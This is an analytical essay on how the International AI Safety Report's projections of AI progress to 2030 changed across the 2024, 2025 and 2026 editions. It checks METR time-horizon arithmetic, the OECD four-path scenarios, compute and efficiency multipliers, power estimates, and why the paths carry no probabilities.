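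Bengio and colleagues extrapolate the 80% version. They write that if the trend holds, AI systems could complete software projects lasting hours by 2027–2028 and days by the end of the decade. Their arithmetic is sound, since four doublings from GPT-5's 26 minutes in August 2025 give about seven hours at the end of 2027, and eight give 111 hours, or 14 working days, in the spring of 2030.

### One rule for each path

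The OECD's headline figures use the 50% horizon. The text of the annex gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes, but the table beside it gives 137. METR's estimate is around 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, so somebody probably misread "2:17" as 217. The error doesn't affect the software projections, which start from the correct figure.

Hobbs and colleagues don't state how many months ahead they projected. Their result of 24 days for constant doubling requires eight doublings of seven months each, or 56 months. Counted from their information cut-off in October 2025, that period would end in June 2030. The table applies their four rules over those 56 months.

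| Path | Rule | Doublings in 56 months | Task length at 50% success | Eight-hour days | Working paper's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Plateau at twice the current horizon | 1 | 4.6 hours | 0.6 | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 4.6 | 57 hours | 7 | 2 days |
| Continues | Every doubling takes seven months | 8 | 585 hours | 73 | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 15.3 | 90,000 hours | 11,000 | More than 1 month |

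On the path where progress stalls, the horizon first doubles once, to 274 minutes, so the path includes about seven months of normal progress before the stall.

If progress slows, the first four doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, a total of 43 months. The fifth would take 20 months, so after 56 months it is a little under two-thirds complete and the horizon is about 57 hours.

If progress continues:

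137 minutes × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes ≈ 585 hours

METR timed people while they worked, so it makes sense to divide the hours by eight, which gives 73 working days. Dividing by 24 gives the working paper's 24 days, but that assumes people work around the clock.

#### How long is a month?

The same problem affects the word "month". Hobbs and colleagues define it as 43,830 minutes, or 730 hours, which is a calendar month counting every hour. Kwa and colleagues use 167 working hours, and say this is because humans cannot work 24 hours a day. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding, uses the same working month, along with an 8-hour day and a 2,000-hour year. One OECD month, as Hobbs and colleagues define it, is therefore about 4.4 working months. At seven months per doubling, that difference equals 15 months of progress.

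If the month-long tasks of "progress continues" take 167 hours, constant doubling reaches them after 43 months, in May 2029. On this path, a government that expects month-long AI projects in 2030 would be a year late. The May 2029 date agrees well with Kwa and colleagues' central estimate of mid-2029, which has an 80% interval about two years wide. By mid-2030, the same curve reaches tasks that take three and a half working months.

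#### An infinite horizon in 2031

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings take 7, 6.3, 5.7 months and so on. Even infinitely many of them add up to a finite time:

7 + 7 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.9² + … = 7 / 0.1 = 70 months

The curve therefore goes to infinity in August 2031. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI system that could do every task human experts can do, at a given success rate, would have an infinite horizon at that rate, because no task would be too long for it. It would still fail at tasks that no expert can do. The date means little, though, because it follows directly from the admittedly arbitrary 10%.

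Hobbs and colleagues also give dates for other rates. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, the path would come about in 2027. At 3% it would take until 2034, and with no acceleration until 2037. They don't say what counts as the path having "come about", but all three dates imply about 20 doublings. Starting from 137 minutes, 20 doublings would give a task of roughly 1,200 working years, far beyond the one month at which they assume the measure breaks down.

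The choice of rate has much less effect on when the horizon reaches a working month, or 167 hours. That would happen in mid-2027 at 30%, in the summer of 2028 at 10%, and in May 2029 with no acceleration.

#### Which trend continues?

The doubling time itself is a bigger uncertainty. Across its confidence interval alone, the 73 working days of "progress continues" could be anything from 39, if the doubling time is 240 days, to about 350, if it is 166 days.

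The horizon may also have grown faster in recent years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the doubling time in software at about four months since 2024. If that pace held, the horizon would double 14 times instead of eight in 56 months, and would reach almost 19 working years in mid-2030.

A constant four-month doubling time would stay ahead of the "accelerates" curve until early 2030, because that curve starts from seven months and needs several years to catch up. So an AI system well above the "accelerates" line in 2027 could mean either that progress had accelerated or that the pace of 2024 had continued.

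Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in the faster trend because it was based on only seven frontier models. They thought it might have come from training models to act as agents, which could be a one-time gain. The OECD's use of the six-year average was defensible, but it makes "progress continues" a cautious reading of the data available in 2025.

### The other six task types

Hobbs and colleagues used METR's cross-domain study to apply the same rules to six other kinds of task. This table uses the OECD's figures for days and months, which count 24 hours in a day.

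| Task type | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 741 minutes | 2.5 months | 1 day | >1 month | 1 month | >1 month |
| Competition mathematics (Mock AIME) | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 3 hours | 17 days | >1 month | >1 month |
| Driving without human intervention (Tesla) | 93 minutes | 20 months | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |
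| Computer use (OSWorld) | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 minutes | 3 hours | >1 month | >1 month |
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | >1 month |
| Simulated robot arm (RLBench) | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | >1 month |

Some of these results are odd. Science questions get a shorter horizon if progress continues than if it slows, presumably because of a misprint. More seriously, computer use starts with a horizon 76 times shorter than software's but overtakes it by 2030 if progress continues. An AI system could then handle a month of work in desktop programs but only 24 days of writing code, which seems implausible. This is probably because the software row uses an average over six years, while the other rows use shorter and more recent trends. With a four-month doubling time for software, computer use would never catch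 up.

The rows also seem to start at different times. Reaching 14 days of web navigation takes 13 doublings of five months each, or 65 months instead of 56, so that projection probably starts in early 2025.

If progress accelerates, each curve becomes infinite after ten times its first doubling time, which the ">1 month" entries don't show. This takes 25 months for science questions, which means some time in 2027, and about 17 years for driving.

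#### Where the numbers come from

METR ran almost no new experiments for the cross-domain study. The researchers combined public AI scores on nine existing benchmarks with whatever they could find about how long the tasks take humans, then fitted the same kind of curve. For the mathematics competition, one researcher, who had taken it four times, assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. For computer use, they took the lengths of recorded demonstrations and adjusted them for humans' 72% success rate. Where only an overall score was available, they assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does in software.

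The 741-minute horizon for science questions looks especially unreliable. On GPQA Diamond, the best models do hardly worse on the questions that take people longest, so there is little evidence of where their success rate would fall to 50%. Estimates made this way can be badly wrong, as with video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gradual decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, so METR left video out of its main results.

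METR calls each benchmark's result fairly noisy and puts more weight on the overall pattern of exponential or faster growth in every domain it examined. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes inferring a task's difficulty from how well AI models do on it. It argues that cross-domain estimates like METR's become more fragile as benchmarks become more varied and open-ended.

Benchmarks are also a biased sample of tasks. Researchers tend to build them where they expect progress soon, and almost any benchmark is cheap to run and score, so developers can train on similar tasks. Benchmarks mostly omit the skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* concludes that horizons can differ by many orders of magnitude between tasks. At the time, the best AI systems solved only a little over 40% of OSWorld tasks that take people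 about two minutes, yet they could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

### Level and slope

An error in the measured horizon affects the projection less than an error in its growth rate. If the true horizon is a tenth of the measured one, every date comes 3.3 doublings, or 23 months, later. If the true doubling time is 14 months instead of seven, constant doubling leads to 37 hours in mid-2030 instead of 585, and 37 hours is below the "slows" path.

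Several well-known objections mainly concern the level. METR's tasks are tidier than real work, with clear instructions, automatic scoring and nobody to coordinate with. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. The average score was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score 9 to 15. Success fell by about eight percentage points with each extra point. If that relationship held beyond the range of the data, success on a research paper would be close to zero.

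However, AI systems improved just as fast on the messier tasks. Among tasks of under an hour, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. This is fairly good evidence that AI systems reach a given success rate later on messier tasks but improve at the same pace, at least for the mild kinds of mess in the sample.

These task lengths also depend on how well the person being timed knows the software. METR gave five problems from its own software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. Measured by a maintainer's time, the 73 working days of "progress continues" might therefore be only 4 to 15. The gap would probably be smaller for long projects, since a newcomer has to learn the software only once. Still,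 the "expert collaborator" this path describes is more like a capable freelancer who is new to the software than an experienced colleague.

The growth rate is harder to check. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for which annotators had estimated the human times, and got a doubling time of about 70 days. Part of the difference from their main result came from those estimates. In a small check, contractors took about 33 minutes on average to solve problems that the annotators had estimated at under 15 minutes. Underestimating the length of short tasks makes early models look weaker and growth look faster. Several of the OECD's other six rows also depend on estimated human times, so their short doubling times may have a similar bias.

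The measurements also rely on few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, points out that frontier models' horizons in 2025 lay between one and four hours, a range with just 14 tasks. A few lucky or unlucky results there can noticeably change a model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues partly address this concern by noting that an unusually easy or hard selection of tasks shifts all models together, so they trust the slope more than any single point. This argument is weaker if the selection is easy at one length and hard at another.

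#### How reliable is reliable enough?

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many jobs need far more than 80% success, and that a success rate good enough for production may require innovations. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the gap between 50% and 80% at two doublings, so AI systems take 14 months to go from succeeding at a task half the time to succeeding 80% of the time. For GPT-5 the gap is slightly larger, about 17 months.

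The gap widens quickly at higher success rates. If GPT-5's fitted curve held all the way to 99%, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute, eight doublings below its 50% horizon. Under constant doubling, AI systems in mid-2030 would then complete tasks of about two hours 99% of the time and 585-hour tasks half the time. The two-hour figure is probably more useful for a hospital or a bank.

The 99% horizon is also much less certain, since the far end of a fitted curve depends on its assumed shape. If an AI system instead had the same chance of a fatal mistake for every minute a task would take a human, as in a model Ord proposes, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be two minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis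 of METR's data, treats the full curve of success against task length as a more complete summary than the 50% horizon. The four paths would have been more informative if they had included a few points on that curve instead of one.

#### Beyond one month

Nobody has measured time horizons long enough to separate the two fastest paths. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A working month is ten times that long, and an OECD month is 46 times that long. The one-month cap is therefore reasonable, but it gives "continues" and "accelerates" the same entry for mathematics and computer use, even though their underlying curves differ greatly.

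Better measurements would take a lot of work. If METR built ten tasks of one working month each and had three people attempt every task, the attempts alone would take 5,010 hours, about twice as long as all the human attempts in the original study.

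## How did the outlook change between the editions of 2024, 2025 and 2026?

Task length is a recent addition to the outlook. Kwa and colleagues published their measure of it in 2025, after the first full edition came out, so the earlier texts describe the future of AI mostly in qualitative terms and with multipliers.

The interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), appeared in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with 96 contributors. The Chair and lead writers then began to issue shorter Key Updates between editions because, as they wrote in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report".

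The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), came out in October and covers capabilities and what they mean for several risks. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) came out in November and covers risk management and technical safeguards. There seem to have been no others. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources still listed only these two on its page *Second key update* (2025) when it revised the page in June 2026.

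### Three speeds become four paths

According to the interim report, experts "variously support the possibility" that capabilities will advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly", and there is no agreed method for predicting the pace. Its highlights say that some experts consider a slowdown "by far most likely", while others consider extremely rapid progress possible or likely. The report does not say how many experts hold each view or what a slowdown would look like.

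The 2025 edition has the same three speeds of progress but makes a stronger claim about them. It says that expert opinion and the available evidence support each one, and that policymakers need to account for all of them. It still doesn't define the speeds, so one person could call a year of progress "rapid" and another could call the same year "extremely rapid" without either being wrong.

Both texts trace the disagreement mainly to whether developers can overcome the weaknesses of current systems with more compute, more data and refinements of existing methods. Optimists point out that scaling has already fixed many weaknesses. For example, early language models could rarely write a coherent paragraph. Sceptics argue that deep learning lacks something fundamental, such as causal reasoning, common sense or a flexible model of the world, and that only a conceptual breakthrough can supply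 it. Such breakthroughs are rare and hard to predict. Even after one, progress could take years, because companies have built their hardware and software around the existing methods.

The interim report calls these views "not necessarily incompatible", because many researchers were already trying to add step-by-step reasoning and autonomous action to existing models. This judgment was sound, because within months reasoning models had overcome some of the weaknesses in mathematics and programming without a new kind of network.

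The 2026 edition replaced the three speeds with the four OECD paths. Bengio explains in his foreword that the aim was to offer "more specific scenarios and forecasts". "Slowly", "rapidly" and "extremely rapidly" correspond roughly to "slows", "continues" and "accelerates". "Stalls" has no counterpart among the old speeds, so the new range includes a slower outcome than the old one did. The new names also describe a change from the recent pace, which makes them easier to check than adverbs like "rapidly".

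The report now also lists more reasons why progress might stall, including falling investment and scarce power as well as the sceptics' earlier argument.

AI-assisted research has gained more prominence in the outlook than any other topic. The 2024 edition gives it one paragraph near the end. The 2025 edition lists it among the key points but adds that its effect on the pace of progress "has received little study". In the 2026 edition, it is a main cause of the fastest projected path. However, the benchmark result cited for this, in which AI agents beat humans at two-hour tasks but not at eight-hour ones, was already in the 2025 edition.

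Government regulation has nearly disappeared from the outlook as a cause of the pace of AI progress. The 2024 and 2025 editions state that the pace depends partly on how governments regulate AI, but decline to discuss it. The 2026 edition mentions export controls and differing national rules as possible barriers, but its projected paths include no government decisions.

The four paths are clearly more useful for planning. A ministry can ask what it would do if AI systems could complete month-long projects by 2030, but it can't do much with "rapidly". However, the new range draws on fewer sources. The old one was presented as reflecting expert opinion in general, whereas the new one comes from a single working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, and most of that paper's outside experts also work on the report.

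### The figures side by side

The table compares the three outlooks. It leaves out the Key Updates, which contain no new projection to 2030.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of progress | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid | Stalls, slows, continues or accelerates |
| Source of the range | Expert opinion | Expert opinion and "available evidence" | OECD scenarios |
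| Growth in training compute | 4× a year | 4× a year | 5× a year |
| Compute by the end of 2026 | 40–100× the largest models of 2023 | About 100× the largest models of 2023 | No figure |
| Compute by 2030 | No figure | 10,000× the largest models of 2023 | 125× or 3,000× today's largest models |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5–3× a year | 3× a year | 2–6× a year |
| Efficiency gain by the end of 2026 | 3–20× | 27× | No figure |
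| Growth in training data | 2.5× a year | 2.5× a year | 2.5× a year |
| Power | Could strain the grid | Unlikely to stop growth before 2030; largest runs need 1–5 GW | Unlikely to stop growth before 2030; largest runs need 4–16 GW |
| Chips | May limit growth | Unlikely to stop growth before 2030 if investment lasts | Unlikely to stop growth before 2030 if investment lasts |
| Numerical probabilities | None | None | For some outcomes, but not for the paths |

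#### Compute

The 2025 edition projects that compute will grow 10,000-fold by 2030, counting from the models of 2023. The 2026 edition projects 3,000-fold growth in its main text and 125-fold growth in its summary, both counting from the models of 2025. These figures are smaller mostly because they start from later models. Measured from GPT-4, the three projections are 10,000-fold, about 30,000-fold and about 1,250-fold. The projection in the 2026 main text is therefore roughly three times that of the 2025 edition, while the one in the summary is about an eighth of it.

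The tripling comes from the rise in the annual growth rate from fourfold to fivefold. The fourfold rate was an average since 2010, and the 2024 edition noted that there was too little data to tell whether the trend had changed in the 2020s.

The comparison also helps explain why the 2026 edition contains inconsistent multipliers. Its technical supplement still has the older 10,000-fold figure, and the surrounding passage on chips closely follows the 2025 edition. Apparently, the growth rate in the main text was updated and the supplement was left unchanged.

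The 125-fold figure may have a similar history. The summary of the 2025 edition gives a multiplier for the end of 2026, three years after the end of 2023, and three years of growth at the new rate of fivefold per year would give 125. Someone may have updated that multiplier and attached the wrong date, which would explain why a projection "by 2030" covers only three years of growth, but this is a guess.

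#### Efficiency

The efficiency figure went from 1.5–3 in 2024 to 3 in 2025 and 2–6 in 2026. The three figures measure different things and the evidence hardly changed, so the increase does not show that algorithms had begun to improve faster.

In the interim report, Bengio and his co-writers describe efficiency as improving tenfold every two to five years across image classification, game-playing and language. Converted to annual rates, this gives

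10^(1/5) ≈ 1.6 and 10^(1/2) ≈ 3.2

which is probably where the range of 1.5 to 3 comes from. It mainly reflects differences between fields.

The 2025 edition's estimate covers only language models, for which the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, a year, which the report rounds to 3. The interim report already contains the same eight-month figure. The range of 2–6 in the 2026 edition is the statistical uncertainty around nearly the same number, from the 2024 study of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. So the upper end doubled from 3 to 6 because the 2026 edition includes the error bars.

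#### Projections for the end of 2026

The two earlier texts contain projections for the end of 2026, which are the first in the series to fall due.

The ranges in the interim report combine different periods. If compute grows fourfold a year, it rises 40-fold in about 2.7 years and 100-fold in about 3.3. Over 2.7 years, efficiency gains of 1.5 to 3 times a year compound to between 3 and 19 times, which matches the published "3x to 20x". Counting back 2.7 years from the end of 2026 gives the spring of 2024, when the interim report was published. The lower compute figure and the efficiency range therefore probably start from publication, while the higher compute figure allows for an earlier start.

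In the 2025 edition, Bengio and his co-writers kept only the top of the compute range, "roughly 100x". They raised the efficiency gain to 27, which is three years at threefold growth. Multiplying compute by efficiency gives the projected growth in effective compute:

- **Interim report:** between 40 × 3 = 120 and 100 × 20 = 2,000
- **2025 edition:** 100 × 27 = 2,700

Within eight months, a single number replaced a wide range for the same date. The number was above the top of that range, though it was based on nearly the same evidence. The 2025 edition labels the threefold yearly rate as having "higher uncertainty", but doesn't repeat that warning for the 27 calculated from it. Over three years, the next edition's range of 2 to 6 would have given anything from 8 to 216.

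### Power, chips and money

Both earlier texts list data, AI chips, capital and local energy capacity as bottlenecks, in almost the same words, but the assessment of these bottlenecks changed in January 2025.

The section headings of the 2024 interim report are cautious. Data bottlenecks "may limit rapid scaling", energy demands "could strain existing electricity infrastructure", and problems with chip production may limit compute. According to the corresponding headings and conclusions of the 2025 edition, there is "likely enough" training data until 2030, developers can probably overcome the chip problems, and energy will probably not prevent growth at current rates before the end of the decade.

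The report's view of physical limits changed from "may be a problem" to "probably won't be before 2030", mainly because of a 2024 Epoch AI study by Sevilla and colleagues that came out between the two texts. The 2025 edition reprints the study's chart of the four ceilings.

A cloud company's purchase of a data centre with a 960-megawatt power supply shows how much the framing changed between the interim report and the 2025 edition. The interim report notes that this supply could power a training run with about 100 times GPT-4's compute, but that developers would need more power within a few years to keep up the pace. The 2025 edition uses the same purchase to support its conclusion that energy will probably not be a bottleneck. Both uses are fair, but one purchase of under a gigawatt is weak evidence about runs that will need several gigawatts.

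The estimate of how much power the largest training runs of 2030 will need rose from 1–5 GW in the 2025 edition to 4–16 GW in the 2026 edition, but the verdict stayed the same. The earlier estimate was probably too low when it was published. The 2025 edition has the energy used in training growing threefold a year. At that rate, the 27 MW of Llama 3.1's cluster would grow to almost 20 GW in six years, or to 6.6 GW if runs also became three times as long. Sevilla and colleagues had used the range 1–5 GW for the power that a single site might have, rather than the power a training run would need.

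The conclusion may still be right, but the report should have explained why its estimate of the electricity needed tripled within a year. Anyone who had planned a grid around the old range would have far too little power.

The International AI Safety Report has become less definite about the years after 2030. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and colleagues consider it more likely than not that "today's pace of scaling will become infeasible after the 2020s" because of limits on data, chips, capital and local energy. In the 2026 edition, only "some experts" expect these resources to become harder to obtain, and Bengio and colleagues add that researchers may find ways around the shortages. They call the balance between these considerations highly uncertain. This leaves governments with less guidance for planning power lines and chip factories, which take years to build.

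The 2026 supplement deals with data, power and chips but leaves out another limit from the 2025 edition, which warns that moving data between very large numbers of chips might make training runs of 10,000 to 10 million times GPT-4's size impossible. The trend was heading for 10,000 times GPT-4, the bottom of that range, by 2030. Leaving the limit out was reasonable, because Sevilla and colleagues had put it no lower than about 150,000 times GPT-4.

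Financial limits on scaling became more prominent between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues mainly considered whether companies could pay for larger training runs, and they concluded that the largest companies had enough cash to scale up their latest runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000. By 2026, they were asking whether customers would ever pay enough to justify the investment, and they put this first among the bottlenecks, ahead of any physical shortage.

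### Inference scaling and the note on o3

The interim report treats inference mostly as a cost. It estimates that OpenAI spent $700,000 a day in 2023 running its systems for users, and discusses the computing power needed to serve a growing number of them.

The report does include one finding that anticipated later developments. Techniques that developers apply after training, such as structuring a model's reasoning or having it write several answers and picking the best, had often improved benchmark results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and in some cases as much as a twentyfold increase. These techniques are cheap, so according to the report, actors with few resources could use them to advance the frontier. But the report's projections for 2026 leave out these gains.

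The January 2025 edition calls the idea "inference scaling" and describes it as a new approach that companies had recently adopted, and as a possible alternative if larger training runs brought diminishing returns. Its main example is OpenAI's o1, which learned from its own chains of thought by analysing which ones led to correct answers. The edition gives differing accounts of how much inference scaling already mattered. Its executive summary credits inference scaling with the recent advances in science and programming, whereas its outlook attributes recent improvements primarily to more compute and data in pre-training and to better algorithms. The two accounts can be reconciled if "recent" means months in the first and years in the second, but that reading is strained.

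The 2025 edition was out of date before it was published. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI shared early test results for its next reasoning model, o3. Bengio responded by adding a Chair's note at the front of the report, and footnotes beside the passages on future progress refer readers to it.

In the note, Bengio writes that o3 did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. On one abstract reasoning test, it made a breakthrough that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He takes this as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate", since letting a model use more compute on a problem may overcome earlier limitations. The extra compute makes the model more expensive to use, but he cites DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, as a sign that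 researchers were reducing the cost.

He also noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew how well o3 handled open-ended tasks, and that there was no evidence yet of its effects in the real world. He advised readers of the report's risk assessments to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote them.

The Chair's note matters for the outlook because it mentions only rapid and extremely rapid progress, while the main text treats slow progress evenly with both. The note changes none of the multipliers, so readers had to decide how much weight to give it, given that it is a page and a half long and written by one person, while the chapter had many contributors.

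The First Key Update, published nine months later, reversed the explanation of progress. It says that reasoning training and inference-time techniques had "primarily driven these advances, rather than simply training larger models". On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 subjects, the best models of August 2025 answered about 26% correctly, compared with less than 5% for models from early 2024. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, the best result rose from about 40% in late 2024 to over 60%.

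Developers were still building larger models, and the four largest training runs to date had all produced models released in 2025. Bengio and colleagues also describe much weaker results on realistic work. The best agents completed 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm and fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer-service simulation. In one evaluation of open-ended web tasks, such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time. In another study, reasoning models' scores fell by up to 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. If inference scaling mainly helps with well-defined test questions, the shift towards it could make benchmark progress a poorer guide to practical usefulness.

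In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues conclude that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training (pre-training), but that more compute for pre-training still helps. The numerical projections hardly reflect the growing role of these later techniques, since they cover the same inputs as in 2024: training compute, data and the efficiency of pre-training.

### Forecasts and task length

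The earlier editions express likelihood only in words. The 2026 edition includes numerical forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute for particular outcomes, and one of them comes close to a probability for a whole path of AI progress. In a pilot study, the institute asked how likely it was that AI would progress three times as fast over the next few years, advancing as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in general.

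Bengio and colleagues add that the estimates rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. They don't say whose estimates, but only the superforecasters' 8% could have risen to 18%. So the superforecasters, who were the most sceptical about a threefold pace, became nearly as open to it as the experts once they assumed that AI was this good at research. Much of their doubt was apparently about whether AI would get that far by then, although 18% still leaves a lot of room for other obstacles.

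A tripled pace differs from the scenario in which progress accelerates, because the pace could triple and then slow again without producing human-level AI. A forecast of a tripled pace is still far more informative than a statement that some experts consider extremely rapid progress "possible or likely", which could mean any probability from 5% to 95%.

Task length first appears in the First Key Update, published in October, which reports that the 50% time horizon rose from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. The 2026 edition, published in February, lists as a key development that AI agents went from tasks of under ten minutes to tasks of about half an hour in a year. The February figures are lower mainly because they are based on a stricter standard of reliability, so the drop from two hours to half an hour does not mean that AI became worse.

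The two pairs also suggest different rates of growth. Going from 18 minutes to two hours takes 2.7 doublings, or one about every four and a half months. Going from ten minutes to thirty takes 1.6 doublings, or one every seven and a half months, though the true growth was somewhat faster because the starting point was "under" ten minutes. The 2026 edition bases its projection on the six-year average of seven months rather than the faster pace reported in the report's own update four months earlier. That choice is cautious, and perhaps sensible after a single exceptional year, but the edition doesn't discuss it.

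Even so, a forecast of task length, such as a horizon of several hours at 80% success, gives later editions a claim they can check. The series lacked such a claim before, because nobody can test whether AI in 2027 is "rapidly" better.

### What stayed the same

None of the three outlooks ranks its paths by likelihood, and all three make their projections conditional. The 2024 and 2025 editions introduce their compute figures with "If recent trends continue", and the 2026 edition uses "If this trend were to continue until 2030". Readers can easily miss this condition when only the multiplier is quoted.

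The main suppliers of data are also the same. Epoch AI provided the charts of training compute in all three editions, and at least one of its researchers belonged to each writing group: Tamay Besiroglu in 2024, Besiroglu and Anson Ho in 2025, and Ho in 2026. Both co-wrote the 2024 study of efficiency in language models. The overlap is understandable, because few other groups collect such data and the writers need people who understand it. But where the three editions agree on the growth of compute, data and efficiency, they are largely repeating one group's estimates. An error in those estimates would probably have survived all three rounds of review.

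In its one brief look back, the 2026 edition states that developments since January 2025 have "largely remained consistent with the rapid AI progress trajectories" of the previous edition. As evidence, it cites more capable and cheaper systems, wider adoption, data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, better agents, the spread of inference scaling, and the routine use of AI tools in developing AI.

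This is the only passage that chooses among the report's own speeds, and it does so in hindsight. It effectively rules out "slowly" for 2025. Beyond that it is hard to evaluate, because the 2025 edition never defined "rapid" and the plural "trajectories" could include the extremely rapid one. Several items on the list are about money and adoption, which can grow quickly while capabilities improve slowly. A comparison with the multipliers of 100 and 27 would have been a stricter test, because those had a date and a base year. Two-thirds of the period they covered had passed by the time the 2026 edition appeared.

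## Why does the report give the paths no probabilities?

Probabilities would also have made the outlook easier to check. The four paths come from an OECD working paper by Hobbs and colleagues, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They explain in the introduction that they gave no probabilities because AI's future is uncertain. They add that current evidence can't rule out any path, and that the experts they interviewed disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own predictions. Bengio and colleagues adopted the paths for the safety report without adding probabilities, citing the lack of consensus on which path is most likely.

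These reasons are weaker than they seem, because probabilities are meant to express uncertainty. A forecaster who can't tell whether it will rain can say 50%. A ministry would also want to know whether a "plausible" path has a 2% or a 60% chance.

Disagreement among experts isn't much of an obstacle to giving probabilities either, as long as a report publishes the spread of opinion along with the average. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a large recurring survey of AI experts by the Forecasting Research Institute. Across all questions, about half of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from differences between experts. If "variation" here means statistical variance, then even if waiting led experts to agree completely on the central estimates, the typical spread would narrow by only about 30%.

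A better reason is that it's hard to assign probabilities to the paths. Probabilities have to add up to 100% across outcomes that don't overlap and leave no gaps, and Hobbs and colleagues write that their paths don't cover every possibility. For example, AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. One forecaster might count that as "continues" and another as "stalls", so their probabilities would measure different things.

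Someone could draw borders between the paths, for example halfway (on a logarithmic scale) between the software time horizons that the working paper's four rules give for mid-2030. These borders would be at about 16, 180 and 7,300 hours. Forecasters could then estimate a probability for each path, but METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so at present nobody could tell which of the three faster paths had occurred. The borders would also be based only on software.

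The writers' mandate to synthesise is a more likely constraint than politics, because the working paper gave them no probabilities for the four paths. They still had some room, because they also drew on the Forecasting Research Institute's work and somebody could have asked its forecasters about the paths. Politics might also have played a part, since dozens of governments and organisations help to review the text and the writers might avoid numbers that any of them could dispute. However, the national nominees only advise, and the writers control the text.

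### What the experts expected

Hobbs and colleagues asked their nine interviewees what level of performance they expected in 2030. The answers matched "progress slows" and "progress continues". Some of the nine also found "accelerates", or even superintelligence, plausible by 2030, and some found a halt plausible. Others doubted that AI would reach human abilities even within decades. Some experts expected slow progress until 2030 but thought AI would reach the level of the "accelerates" path later.

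So the working paper does contain a ranking, with the two middle paths ahead of the two outer ones. It is very rough, because the paper doesn't say how many experts expected each level. We also can't tell much from an expert's expected level about how likely they consider the extremes. Someone who gives "continues" 40%, "accelerates" 30%, "slows" 25% and "stalls" 5% would probably name "continues" when asked what to expect, even though they think human-level AI by 2030 is quite likely.

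The *International AI Safety Report* leaves these expectations out of its summary of the paths, but the surrounding text suggests similar ones. It says that current trends are consistent with continued improvement, and that experts expect AI to advance substantially by 2030 if growth in its inputs continues. One heading reads "Experts expect progress in problem-solving to continue". A few pages later, the report lists "progress stalls" as one of four plausible paths and gives it the same space and standing as the others. A careful reader will conclude that the writers consider a stall less likely than continued progress, but can't tell how much less.

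Bengio and colleagues also include probabilities for narrower questions, such as how well AI will do on a mathematics benchmark, so they don't object to probabilities in general.

### A pilot study of faster progress

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that comes closest to giving a whole path a probability. The median AI forecasting expert gave a threefold pace of progress a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. METR designed the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute.

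The survey had 18 participants. Eight were experts in forecasting AI. Of these, one had a doctorate in computer science, one had a relevant master's degree and three more had done machine learning research. The other ten were superforecasters, who had finished in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament or had predicted accurately on a public forecasting site. METR warns that the eight don't represent AI experts in general. The median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth, so one changed answer can move it noticeably. Bengio and colleagues call the study a pilot but don't give its size.

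Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The question allowed about three months for adapting older algorithms to a larger scale.

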